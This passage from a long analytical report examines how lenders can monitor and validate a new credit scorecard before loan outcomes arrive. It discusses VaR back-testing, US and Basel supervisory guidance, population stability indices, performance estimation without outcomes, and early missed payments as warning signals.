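Outcomes usually arrive promptly in trading, where supervisors had a working back-test before they let banks use their own estimates for credit risk. The Federal Reserve and the OCC used the trading back-test as a well-known example of back-testing in SR 11-7.

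The test concerns value-at-risk (VaR), a forecast of how much a bank could lose on its trading positions over a set period. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is €10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. A loss of €12 million would be an "exception". Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the bank counts its exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model would produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

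The bank counts twice, once using its actual profits and losses and once using the profit or loss it would have made if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged, since the forecast did not cover trades made during the day. The higher count decides the result.

An accurate model can perform badly in a given year by chance, so the Basel Committee sorts the results into three zones, often called traffic lights. The zone determines the multiplier applied to the capital figure that the bank's model calculates. The probabilities below come from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

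| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate (exceptions on 1% of days) | Chance if the model is faulty (exceptions on 3% of days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

Five exceptions raise the multiplier by 13%, and ten raise it by a third. In the red zone, the supervisor may also stop the bank from using the model. The Committee rejected a single cut-off because none would work well. For example, a limit of five exceptions would fail about 11% of accurate models and still pass 44% of models with exceptions on 2% of days. In the amber zone, the Committee wants supervisors to encourage the bank to present more information before the supervisors act.

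By the end of December 2026, a trading model launched on the same day as the scorecard will have about 250 results, while the lender will have used the scorecard to decide 60,000 loans and will not have one complete cohort. The Committee counts a day as an exception if the bank cannot calculate its VaR or its profit and loss. If a lender treated unknown loan outcomes the same way, it would have to fail its scorecard throughout the first year.

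Even after the January cohort closes, the lender cannot easily tell a bad model from a bad economy. It can tell with near certainty whether it had 200 defaults or 400, but all 5,000 borrowers lived through the same year. The trading test uses 250 separate days, which the Committee's probabilities assume are independent, whereas a loan portfolio would take 250 years to produce 250 separate one-year results.

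In *Credit Risk Modelling* (1999), a Basel Committee task force wrote that validating credit models is "fundamentally more difficult" than back-testing trading models, and that a similar standard for credit would need "an impractical number of years of data". When the Committee later let banks use their own estimates to calculate credit capital, it set the formula itself. Banks therefore have to back-test their PDs, which is feasible, but not a forecast of the worst losses in a century.

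Even the trading test uses a substitute. Banks calculate trading capital over horizons longer than a day, but the Committee tests one-day forecasts because trading portfolios change too much over longer periods for the comparison to mean much. A lender also uses a substitute when it treats early missed payments as evidence about 12-month defaults. Its evidence is weaker, because a VaR model can produce a one-day forecast to test, whereas the scorecard doesn't forecast early missed payments.

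### The claim against each text

Solozobov's claim fits the IRB rules best. Without outcomes, a bank cannot make the yearly comparison that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires. A scorecard launched in January 2026 and tested by calendar year has its first result in January 2028.

However, the Committee's minimum data histories let a bank test a new model on earlier borrowers, and its margins of conservatism allow for limited data. The Committee evidently expected recent loans to make a portfolio look safer than it is. In a footnote on retail loans, it observes that default rates in some countries peak several years after lending. Banks should therefore check whether the loans in their data are about as old as the loans they now hold, and add a margin if they are not or if lending is growing fast. This clearly applies to the lender, whose 2026 loans are all less than a year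 old.

The Basel Committee has also addressed portfolios with few defaults, such as loans to governments. In a newsletter on validation, it accepted that no single method suits every portfolio and that back-testing may be difficult for some. Its *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005) then responded to banks' concerns about limited loss data, and its consolidated guidelines of January 2026 also cover the subject. Scarce outcomes are a different problem from late ones. The lender will have about 200 defaults to study if it waits a year, whereas a bank that lends to governments might wait ten years and see none.

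The claim also fits many performance thresholds. Under both SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, a bank should consider changing a model when results stay outside limits it has set. If the lender sets its limit on the default rate of complete cohorts, then however bad the loans are, no cohort can breach it before February 2027, and the monitoring report will show no problem for more than a year.

A bank can avoid this by choosing its threshold carefully. Suppose the lender acts as soon as the January cohort passes 227 defaults, the top of the range that chance would usually produce. If the cohort eventually has 400 defaults, occurring at a steady pace from mid-May, the count will pass 227 in October 2026. A count below 227 in October would still be inconclusive.

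Solozobov names SR 11-7 as a requirement that assumes outcomes arrive on time, but its passages on early-warning metrics and scarce data do not fit that claim. The agencies also warned that a bank whose credit models lagged behind changes in its lending standards could make costly decisions "before deterioration in model performance becomes apparent". This warning implies that they did not assume outcomes arrive on time.

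The claim that the requirements assume outcomes that do not yet exist is even less accurate for SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies let the form of outcomes analysis depend on data availability, and the timing of validation depend on data limitations. A bank therefore cannot fall short of the guidance merely because its loans are too new to have outcomes.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires a provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance, but does not specify that the data must be outcomes. During the first year, a provider could use application data, complaints and early arrears. It would still need defaults to show that the system's predictions were accurate, so to some extent the requirement does assume outcomes that do not yet exist. Under Regulation B, by contrast, a lender that buys a scorecard validates it once the lender has enough credit experience,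 and under IFRS 9 a lender can rely on the losses of similar lenders.

The claim is too broad to describe regulation in general, because most of these texts either allow for late outcomes or don't mention them. Solozobov's narrower point, that regulators have not defined what evidence is adequate while banks wait for outcomes, holds for all of them.

### What no text settles

For trading models, the Basel Committee has decided what a bank measures, how much evidence it needs before approval (a one-year back-testing report) and how much each result adds to its capital requirement. Nobody has made the same decisions for lending models whose outcomes have not yet arrived.

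It is unclear how far a bank can rely on a proxy measure, which is something it can observe now that stands in for an outcome it does not yet know. In SR 11-7, the agencies said that early-warning metrics could not replace a back-test, but they did not say what the metrics could justify. Suppose 3% of the January borrowers are 30 days late by June, when the lender expected 2%. One bank might halve its lending in band 1 and another might make no change, and both could defend their choice under the guidance. The commentary to Regulation B lets banks rely on proxies far more, because it accepts a comparison of applicant populations, with no repayment data, as a sufficient periodic review.

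Solozobov proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how sufficient a bank's evidence is, but sets the weights by judgement and leaves each organisation to decide what to do when the score is low. A supervisor would have to settle both points before adopting the score as a standard.

The texts also do not specify how long a model may run without a completed back-test. Suppose a lender replaces its scorecard every December. It would retire each version before its first cohort's outcomes were complete, and could lend for ten years without back-testing a scorecard still in use. Under SR 11-7, the lender should still have carried out the longer back-test, but the agencies set no deadline. Under SR 26-2, it need not do one. An IRB bank must report a comparison every year, but can use older borrowers' results to do so for a new model.

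Solozobov suggests, as a hypothesis, that banks check models against confirmed outcomes at intervals of less than 30 days. That figure depends on an assumption in the fraud simulation about how fast evidence goes stale. A fraud team could do this because it learns of some frauds within days, but a lender could not, because no borrower can default in the first 30 days.

Finally, no text defines an acceptable early-warning measure. One bank might track the share of borrowers who are 30 days late after three instalments, and another the share who are 60 days late after six. The earlier measure will include people who forgot to set up a payment. The later one is closer to default, but the bank must lend for several more months before it has a figure. Regulators could require banks to show how well a measure predicted defaults in earlier cohorts before relying on it, but none of these texts includes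 that requirement. Banks therefore use conventions with unknown error rates. Solozobov gives the example of treating a population stability index above 0.2 as a significant shift. The error rates of the VaR test, by contrast, are known and appear in the table above.

### Whether the 2026 change narrows the gap

In April 2026 the US agencies almost eliminated the difference between what supervisors ask for and what a bank can produce. A bank can now match its validation to the data it has, and need not hold an annual review before any cohort is complete. It can also focus its effort on loans where delayed outcomes matter, such as long mortgages, and put less into loans that borrowers repay within a month. The agencies still describe monitoring as part of sound practice and advise people who use a model's output to understand its limitations.

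The change from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2 has lengthened the period in which a bank does not know whether its model works. Borrowers take as long to default as they did before, but US supervisors no longer ask banks to look at early evidence. Under SR 11-7, a bank that could not back-test was also supposed to keep senior management fully informed. SR 26-2 specifically mentions informing people about limitations when a bank uses a model before completing validation. That advice does not cover a scorecard that passed validation on 2024 loans, even if nobody has yet tested it on 2026 borrowers.

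Incentives make this worse. An overly generous scorecard brings in more customers and interest at first, and the losses come later. The agencies warned in SR 11-7 that people who use a model are less likely to challenge it when its results benefit them. A validator who wanted the lending business to pay for monthly reports on early arrears could once cite that guidance, but now has to persuade the business that the reports are worthwhile.

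The change probably widens the gap overall. SR 11-7 already allowed for late outcomes, so banks could comply without the agencies relaxing their requirements. Lenders could also meet the dropped requirement with little effort. Banks whose models are immaterial lose little from the change. The risk is that banks with large portfolios of long loans will stop looking at early results. The guidance is less than eight months old, so it is too soon to know how many will.

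## Checking a model before any outcomes arrive

The lender granted its first loans on 1 January 2026, and the first instalments fell due in February. Until then it had no repayment data, but it had the applications, the scores, the decisions of its staff and the code behind them. A bank can use these to find out in the first week whether a scorecard is running correctly and whether applicants resemble the people in the development data, but not whether the new borrowers will repay.

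### Data and code

A good scorecard can fail because someone installed it wrongly. The OCC described process verification in the examiners' handbook it withdrew in April 2026. Banks were to check the input data, let only approved people change the code, log every change, and review the reports that used the model's output. The handbook repeated SR 11-7's warning that spreadsheets and small databases that staff build for themselves are especially prone to error.

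The most direct test is to recalculate the live system's scores with separately written code. A validator might do this for 500 live applications and compare the two sets of scores, which should match exactly for a points-based scorecard. If 12 scores differ and all 12 applicants have two jobs, the validator can start by checking how each calculation handles a second job.

The lender should also count the blank, impossible and repeated values in each field every day. If 3% of applicants in the development data had no credit file and the live feed has no such applicants, the bureau has probably started sending zeros instead of blanks.

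Some faults matter much more than others. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) presents tests that estimate, without recent outcomes, how much performance an organisation would recover by repairing each fault. A lender can make a rough estimate by hand. If a fault moves 400 borrowers a month from band 1 to band 2, the lender expects 5% of them to default instead of 10%, and so underestimates defaults by 20. A fault that misspells employers' names changes no scores and can wait.

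These checks find mistakes in applying the scorecard but not in the scorecard itself. For example, the code can correctly add points for ten years with one employer even if that no longer predicts a lower risk of default.

### Stability of inputs and scores

To calculate the population stability index (PSI) of a score or input, the lender sorts its current borrowers and a reference group, usually the development data, into the same bands. It makes this calculation for each band and adds up the results:

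(current share − reference share) × ln(current share ÷ reference share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender's borrowers become somewhat riskier, so the shares in the five bands move from 20% each to 25%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 15%.

| Band | Reference share | Current share | Difference | ln(current ÷ reference) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.0112 |
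| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.0019 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 | −0.105 | 0.0021 |
| 5 (safest) | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.0144 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.0296 |

Banks commonly treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.2 as a moderate shift and anything higher as a significant one. This population's PSI of 0.03 is well within the stable range, but its average predicted default rate has risen from 4.0% to about 4.5%. The lender should therefore expect 227 defaults from a month's loans instead of 200, and it is undercharging if it set its interest rates for a 4% default rate.

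PSI also doesn't show whether risk has risen or fallen. If the shares moved the other way, to 15%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 25%, the PSI would still be 0.03, but the predicted default rate would fall to about 3.5%. After the lender moved onto a price-comparison website, band 1 grew to 30% and band 5 shrank to 10%. This larger shift produces a PSI of only 0.11, which barely counts as moderate, although predicted defaults have risen by 23%. The lender should therefore report the average predicted default rate next to the PSI every month, which takes no extra data.

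Concept drift does not affect either figure. Suppose the shares stay at 20% each while the true default rate in every band rises by a quarter, to 12.5%, 6.25%, 3.5%, 1.9% and 0.9%. The overall default rate rises to 5%, or 250 defaults, but the PSI is zero and the average predicted rate is still 4%.

PSI becomes infinite if one population contains a value that the other lacks, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out. For example, a new comparison website that is absent from the development data has a reference share of zero. The lender could substitute a small number for the zero, but the PSI then depends on the number chosen. If 10% of applicants now use the website, that category alone adds 0.21 to the PSI with a substitute share of 1%, and 0.69 with a substitute share of 0.01%.

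A large PSI doesn't necessarily mean that the model has got worse. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested drift detectors on a model that estimates the state of radio channels, tuning each detector to give false alarms 5% of the time on reference data. On new data, the input-drift detector flagged 43% of the periods in one set where the model was working well, but only 13% in another where it was badly degraded. Consumer credit is very different from radio signals, and drift alarms could match performance more closely for loans, but the way drift is calculated doesn't guarantee that.

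### Where the cut-offs came from

The usual PSI cut-offs have little justification. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace both the index's name and its thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis. In an example, Lewis treated a PSI below 0.10 as needing no action, 0.10 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and more than 0.25 as a change that might require rebuilding the model. The thresholds did not correspond to any stated size of shift and did not depend on the number of applicants. Some later sources lowered the upper threshold to 0.2, including *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, part of the documentation for Minitab's statistics software.

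How much the PSI varies by chance depends on the sample size. If the population has not changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of borrowers roughly follows a chi-square distribution, whose average is the number of bands minus one. For 5,000 borrowers in five bands, the PSI would therefore average 4 ÷ 5,000, or 0.0008, and would exceed 0.0019 in only one month in 20. The lender's PSI of 0.03 is more than 15 times 0.0019, so the shift is almost certainly real, even though it is small enough to be classed as stable under the cut-off.

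In small samples, the PSI can instead be high when nothing has changed. Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 applicants in ten bands from an unchanged population, and the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of trials. Minitab advises that PSI tends to increase with sample size and that larger samples may justify higher thresholds. That is backwards for this formula, because random noise in the index shrinks as the sample grows.

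Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, show how to add error bars to PSI, using the fact that it equals the Jeffreys divergence, which statisticians have studied since the 1940s. In weekly data on loan applicants' credit inquiries, they found that PSI spiked in April 2020 and then showed a smaller but lasting rise from May. The spike came when lockdown had cut applications to as few as 82 in a week, and its error bars were very wide. With 82 applications in ten bands, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.11. They judge that only the rise from May called for action. Error bars help separate a real shift from noise, but they don't show whether the shift matters.

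Potgieter and colleagues deal with that by asking the bank to choose the largest change it will tolerate in any band's share. The change in the predicted default rate then cannot exceed that tolerance multiplied by the sum of the bands' default rates. The lender's five rates add up to 20%, so with a tolerance of five percentage points, the predicted rate could move by at most one point, from 4% to 5%. If the lender can accept a move of only 0.4 points, it needs a tolerance of two points, and the shift in the table exceeds that in bands 1 and 5. This is a better starting point than 0.1 or 0.2 because the lender begins with an error whose cost it can estimate.

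### Overrides by staff

Loan officers sometimes know things that aren't on the application form. Suppose they reject 2% of the applicants whom the scorecard approves in January and 6% in June, mostly people from the comparison website whose income they could not confirm. The officers may be seeing forged payslips. The scorecard gives those applicants full points for income, and the PSI on income might barely move.

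To find out why overrides have increased, the lender has to record the reason, score band, sales channel and officer for each one. If one officer accounts for the whole increase, the lender should talk to that officer. If every officer is rejecting more people from the same website, the lender should look at the website.

Overrides are still a weak signal. A new manager or a stricter policy can raise the count without a change in the applicants, and Solozobov notes that operational signals of this kind usually trail the underlying change by days or weeks. A lender that approves most loans automatically will have few overrides. The officers may also be wrong, and the lender can check this only for applicants they approved against the scorecard's advice, because those they rejected have no loan to default on.

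### Comparing the scorecard with another model

A benchmark or rival model takes more work to run because the bank has to score every application twice. The OCC's handbook described a "challenger" model, which developers typically build alongside the chosen model and validators can keep running to track performance. If the main model deteriorated, the bank could use the challenger to guide an overlay or as a temporary replacement. Some companies run such models continuously. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* reports that Adyen, a payments company, runs "ghost" models that score live payments but don't affect decisions.

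The lender should compare the two models case by case. Both might predict a 4% default rate across 5,000 borrowers but place 600 of them two or more risk bands apart. A reviewer who reads a sample of those 600 files may find that the models treat self-employed people differently, or that one of them misreads a field.

A challenger built on the same old loans misses the same recent changes as the scorecard, so one built on newer data is more useful. Suppose a credit bureau refits its own score in July 2026, using loans that many lenders granted up to July 2025. The lender's scorecard uses loans only up to January 2025, so the bureau has six more months of borrowers. If the bureau's score predicts 5% defaults for the lender's customers and the scorecard predicts 4%, the relationship between applicants' details and default may have changed. The bureau's evidence comes from other lenders' customers,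 who may differ from the lender's own, but it includes newer outcomes, which a PSI calculation does not.

### Changing the inputs on purpose

In a sensitivity test, validators change an input and see how the score changes. The 2021 handbook, quoting SR 11-7, recommended changing several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions, and trying extreme values to find where a model becomes unreliable. It said banks should repeat the tests after launch and watch for live cases that approached those limits.

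For example, the lender could raise every applicant's income by 5% to imitate a year of wage inflation. If this moves 300 of 5,000 applicants into a safer band, the lender knows that its default forecast will fall as wages rise, even if the applicants' bills rise just as fast. The lender might also find that the development data contained hardly anyone whose debts exceeded their annual income. It could then count such applicants each month, because the scorecard's predictions for them are based on very little data.

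The tests show how the score responds but not whether the response is right. They can also mislead a careless validator. For example, doubling an applicant's rent doesn't change the score if the scorecard doesn't use rent, but the validator might record the unchanged score as a sign of stability.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own probabilities

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy before any outcomes exist. The best known is confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), part of the open-source software library NannyML. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) applies CBPE to objects in the sky and gives the formulas. The steps for the scorecard would be as follows.

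1. Using past loans with known outcomes, adjust the predicted probabilities until they are calibrated.
2. Choose a threshold above which a loan counts as a predicted default. Take 8%, so that only band 1 counts.
3. For each loan above the threshold, add its probability to the expected number of correct warnings, and one minus its probability to the expected number of false alarms.
4. For each loan below the threshold, add its probability to the expected number of missed defaults, and one minus its probability to the expected number of loans correctly passed.
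5. Calculate the usual accuracy measures from the four totals.

The January cohort gives 100 correct warnings, 900 false alarms, 100 missed defaults and 3,900 loans correctly passed. So the scorecard's riskiest band catches an estimated half of all defaults.

The method is sound if the probabilities are calibrated for current applicants, because their sum is then the expected number of defaults. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves this for classifiers that screen AI systems' traffic. It adds that a calibration fitted to one period's outcomes may not hold after conditions change.

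The expected defaults in the calculation are the 100 correct warnings plus the 100 missed defaults, and their total of 200 is the scorecard's own forecast. The table shows what the lender would see for a month's 5,000 loans under different changes.

| What changes | PSI of scores | Defaults estimated by CBPE | Actual expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Shares move to 25, 22, 20, 18 and 15% | 0.03 | 227 | 227 |
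| Shares move to 30, 20, 20, 20 and 10% | 0.11 | 247 | 247 |
| True default rate rises by a quarter in every band | 0 | 200 | 250 |
| True default rate doubles in every band | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Shares move to 25, 22, 20, 18 and 15%, and every band's rate rises by a quarter | 0.03 | 227 | 283 |

CBPE is useful when only the mix of borrowers changes, because it converts a shift in the bands into an expected number of defaults. As long as the mix stays the same, it estimates 200 defaults however many borrowers actually default. Solozobov calls this circular because the method depends on calibration, which concept drift destroys.

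Calibration can also fail when only the inputs change. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared several methods of this kind on image classifiers. On a standard set of small, artificially altered photographs, estimates of sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are right) based on raw confidence scores were off by an average of 40 percentage points. The best corrections reduced the error to 8.5 points. With an error of that size, the scorecard's estimated catch rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 59%.

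### Learning from earlier declines, and buying a few outcomes

A bank with a long history of model signals and outcomes can train a second model to predict when the first is failing. For each past month, it records the signals it had at the time, such as drift in the scores, and the performance it measured later when the outcomes arrived. The second model, or meta-model, learns which signals came before a decline. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, by Mastercard researchers Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), describes a system of this kind called PRODEM. Solozobov objects that PRODEM uses private data, works only month by month, and has no stated limits on the reliability of its signals.

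For a new lender, the larger obstacle is its short history. At the end of 2028 it will have 24 complete cohorts, all from the same two years of lending. If those years include no serious decline, the meta-model will have no example to learn from. Even with 20 years of records, a meta-model can only learn to recognise the kinds of failure the bank has already had.

A bank can also pay to obtain a few outcomes early. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true outcomes with the model's predictions for the remaining cases. Suppose a fraud model predicts that 0.5% of 100,000 card payments are fraudulent. Investigators call the cardholders behind 2,000 randomly chosen payments and find 16 frauds, compared with the 10 implied by the model's predictions. The model's estimate was too low by 6 in 2,000, or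 0.3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it responds to concept drift. Methods that use no outcomes can limit false alarms only by assuming something about the model's calibration, and they usually need many more cases.

This method suits fraud because a bank can ask a cardholder today whether a payment was genuine. A lender can't find out in January 2026 whether a borrower will default later, because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

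### Solozobov's two experiments

Solozobov tested how well such checks work in two studies, both with simple models and both with drift that Solozobov added to real data.

The first used 590,540 online card payments over 182 days, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a fraud model on the first 30 days and monitored the next five 30-day periods. The monitors covered the distribution of scores, 52 input variables and the model's uncertainty. Solozobov ran each period in four versions: unchanged; with random noise added to three inputs; with noise added and the outcomes of 3% to 30% of payments reversed; and with unchanged inputs but a growing share of frauds relabelled as genuine.

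| Drift added | Periods in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Inputs only | 5 of 5 |
| Inputs and outcomes (mixed) | 5 of 5 |
| Outcomes only (concept drift) | 0 of 5 |

The perfect scores in the first two rows come from a test that was easier than monitoring a model at a bank. Solozobov counted drift as detected if the monitoring score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same period without the added drift. A bank has no drift-free version of its current data to compare with. The noise also pushed the PSI of the inputs to between 12.9 and 15.1, more than 50 times the 0.25 threshold. Gradual changes in real payments would be harder to detect.

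In the third row, the relabelling cut the fraud rate to 0.2% by the last period. Solozobov's evidence score for that period was 0.294 out of 1 when calculated without outcomes, the same as with no added drift, and 0.008 when calculated with them. A bank would worry more about a rise in fraud, but the monitors would not have detected that either.

The second study, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, used 1.37 million LendingClub loans from 2008 to 2018. Solozobov trained a loan-default model on the 2008 loans and ran four monitors on each later year. This time the data drifted a lot on their own. Without added noise, the PSI of the inputs was above 0.5 in every year from 2009, and the combined alarm was "critical" from 2011 to 2018. Adding noise raised the combined alarm score only in 2011, because from 2012 the score was already at its maximum.

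An alarm that stays on for eight years soon stops being useful. Solozobov describes the design as a stress test, which is fair, since few lenders would keep a 2008 model unchanged for a decade. But the yearly figures show that drift and losses can be only loosely connected. The PSI of the scores peaked at 1.03 in 2013, when 16% of borrowers defaulted, and was 0.82 in 2017, when 27% did. In 2009 the PSI of the scores was only 0.014, although the inputs had already shifted well past the usual threshold, so a lender that watched only the scores would have missed the shift.

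Solozobov also reversed the outcomes of 3% to 25% of the loans without changing the inputs. Every monitor gave exactly the same reading in all ten years. This was certain in advance because the monitors don't use outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result only as confirmation that the software works as designed.

### Why no cleverer method will do

Checks that use no outcomes cannot detect concept drift, because they use only the applications and the scores calculated from them. For example, the same 5,000 people could apply with the same details in two versions of March 2026, one in which 4% of them will default and another in which 8% will because rents have risen. The applications and scores would be identical in both versions, so any check based on them would give the same result.

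The argument still holds when applicants vary by chance from month to month, as long as their details follow the same distribution in both versions. An alarm that goes off in 5% of good months will then also go off in 5% of bad ones. Adding more applicants or more rival models trained on the same data won't change that.

A bank can only overcome this problem with an assumption or new information. Some researchers track how many cases fall near a model's decision boundary, assuming that a change in outcomes will also change the pattern of cases there. This may work when fraudsters who adopt a new trick also change how their payments look, but Solozobov points out that it fails when they deliberately imitate genuine customers. Other methods assume that change is gradual, which isn't true when defaults rise suddenly.

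Collecting new information is more dependable. The lender cannot see the rise in rents because neither its scorecard nor its monitoring uses rent. If it asked applicants for their rent and tracked the answers without scoring them, the PSI of that field would start to move within weeks. Adding rent to X in this way would turn some of the concept drift into input drift. The lender would then know that borrowers' circumstances had changed, but not how many more of them would default.

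The same applies to local unemployment and anything else that affects repayment but isn't in the scorecard. The lender has to guess in advance which of these will matter. From February 2026 it can also see which borrowers miss their first instalments.

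## Using early missed payments as a warning

The lender's first borrowers miss an instalment in February 2026, about three months before any of them can default. These missed payments are the first evidence from the lender's own borrowers that can reveal concept drift, because they depend on how people repay as well as on what they put in their applications. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* lists early outcomes among seven kinds of proxy measure, but Solozobov tested only three of the other kinds. Missed payments are the obvious candidate for the early-warning metrics in SR 11-7.

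### What a lender can count

The earliest measure is first-payment default. *What Lenders Need to Know About First Payment Default* (Nguyen, 2024) defines it as a borrower's failure to make the initial payment. Despite the name, the borrower may still catch up. If a loan is made on 15 January with the first instalment due on 15 February, and the lender counts that instalment as missed once it is 30 days late, the lender will know by 17 March whether the borrower missed it.

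A month later, the lender can count borrowers who were 30 days past due at any time in their first three months. This measure covers the first two instalments. It should include borrowers who have since caught up, such as someone who was late in March and paid in April.

A cohort curve plots the share of a cohort that has fallen behind, or defaulted, against the age of its loans. The lender can compare the April and January cohorts when each is three months old. Comparing whole portfolios can mislead, because arrears depend heavily on the age of the loans. KBRA's *U.S. Marketplace Consumer Loan ABS Index* (2026) reports that the share of loans at least 30 days late rose by 0.26 percentage points in a month, mainly because loans from late 2025 were reaching the age at which arrears level off. Losses fell in the same month. Growth lowers the share of late loans in a portfolio, because it adds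 loans too new to be late.

A roll rate is the share of the balance at one stage of lateness that moves to the next stage within a month. In an example from the OCC's *Installment Lending* (2016), a handbook for examiners, 43% of balances that are 30 days late reach 60 days, 67% of those reach 90, and 72% of those reach 120, when the bank writes them off. Multiplying the three rates gives 21%, the share of 30-day balances that the bank should expect to lose.

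The OCC considers roll rates accurate for forecasting losses up to about nine months ahead. Beyond that, most losses come from borrowers who are paying on time today, and roll rates are slow to reflect changes in those borrowers' credit quality. Some borrowers also go bankrupt without first passing through the stages of delinquency.

### Choosing a measure on past cohorts

An early measure is useful only if it has tended to rise when 12-month defaults later rose. The lender can test this on loans it made before 2026. Suppose it has 24 monthly cohorts of 5,000 loans from 2023 and 2024. For each cohort, it calculates several early measures and divides the cohort's 12-month defaults by each.

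| Early measure | Available after | Usual number per 5,000 loans | 12-month defaults per early case, average and range | Forecasts across that range, if the average gives 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First instalment 30 days late | 2 months | 25 (0.5%) | 8 (5 to 12) | 2.5% to 6.0% |
| 30 days past due by month three | 3 months | 80 (1.6%) | 2.5 (2.2 to 2.8) | 3.5% to 4.5% |
| 60 days past due by month six | 6 months | 100 (2.0%) | 2.0 (1.9 to 2.1) | 3.8% to 4.2% |

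The lender also needs enough cases to notice a change. If risk rose by 30%, it would see about 33 missed first instalments instead of 25, an increase of only 1.5 standard deviations, which happens by chance fairly often. The month-three count would rise from 80 to 104, or 2.7 standard deviations. The month-six count would rise by 3.0 standard deviations, but the lender would have granted another 15,000 loans by then. The month-three measure is therefore the best first warning for this lender, and the month-six measure can confirm it.

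The test is fair only if each forecast uses only the data the lender had at the time. In mid-October 2024, when the lender had the month-three count for its June cohort, it could have calculated ratios only for cohorts granted up to September 2023. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-based GRU and LSTM for Loan Default Early Prediction* (2025) notes that few studies leave a gap between the last payment data and the defaults they predict, so researchers know little about how early their models could warn a lender.

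The lender must also decide how much history to use. *The loss optimisation of loan recovery decision times using forecast cash flows* (2020) describes how a period that is too short can miss seasonal effects, while one that is too long may no longer represent current borrowers or markets.

The OCC recommends a similar method, which it calls "early warning analysis". A bank takes the loans its developers used to build the scorecard, measures how they had performed after 12, 15 and 18 months, and uses those results to project current loans' performance over 24 to 36 months. Developers therefore have to save the monthly payment records, not just the final outcomes.

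The OCC calls waiting up to three years for a valid test "unsafe and unsound." This is much stronger than anything in SR 26-2, although the OCC's statement predates the phrase's binding definition of August 2026.

### The January cohort's warning

The last January loans are three months old on 30 April 2026, and the lender finishes checking the data on 15 May. It expected 80 borrowers to have been 30 days past due and finds 104.

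The standard deviation of the count is √(5,000 × 0.016 × 0.984), or about 8.9, so 104 is about 2.7 standard deviations above the expected 80. If loans go bad independently and the underlying rate is always 1.6%, a count this high would occur by chance in fewer than one cohort in 100.

The underlying rate also varies, because borrowers in the same cohort face the same economy. If it usually varies by 0.15 percentage points, or about 7.5 loans, the standard deviation rises to 11.6 loans and the gap shrinks to 2.1 standard deviations. More cohorts would help. If February and March were as bad as January, the lender would have 312 cases by mid-July instead of the expected 240, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

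To project the 12-month default rate, the lender multiplies the early rate by the historical ratio:

104 ÷ 5,000 = 2.08%

2.08% × 2.5 = 5.2%

That is 260 defaults instead of the predicted 200. The lowest and highest ratios among past cohorts, 2.2 and 2.8, give projections of 4.6% and 5.8%. This range is too narrow because the count of 104 is partly chance, and a cohort with the same underlying risk could easily have produced 84 or 124. Allowing for both sources of error widens the range to about 4.0% to 6.4%. The lender can therefore be fairly sure that early arrears have risen, but less sure that defaults will exceed 4%.

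The warning comes nine months before the lender can test the complete cohort, on 15 February 2027. The lender will grant another 45,000 loans in that time.

The lender should also check which risk bands the late borrowers are in. The usual 80 cases divide into about 40, 20, 11, 6 and 3 from the riskiest band to the safest. If the 104 divide into 52, 26, 14, 8 and 4, every band has risen by roughly the same proportion, so the scorecard still ranks borrowers correctly but its predicted rates are too low. If they divide into 42, 21, 12, 7 and 22, the safest band accounts for 19 of the 24 extra cases, and the scorecard is putting some risky borrowers in that band.

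*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) makes the same distinction for mortgages that borrowers repay early. Each month, Xu takes the number of prepayments as given and tests whether the borrowers who prepaid were the ones with the highest scores. In data from January 2016 to August 2025, a test of the overall level of prepayments raised an alarm in January 2018 for both a model retrained every year and one left unchanged. A test for a weaker link between scores and prepayment raised no alarm for either model. However, a different rule, designed to detect any change in the link, signalled a decline in the unchanged model in April 2018.

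Xu also found that changes in the loans and in the number of prepayments could account for 70% to 78% of the monthly variation in the retrained model's AUC, even with a constant link. One month of poor AUC is therefore not enough to show that a scorecard has stopped working. A lender with only about 100 early cases per cohort would have a noisier monthly AUC than Xu's.

### Using loans that are still running

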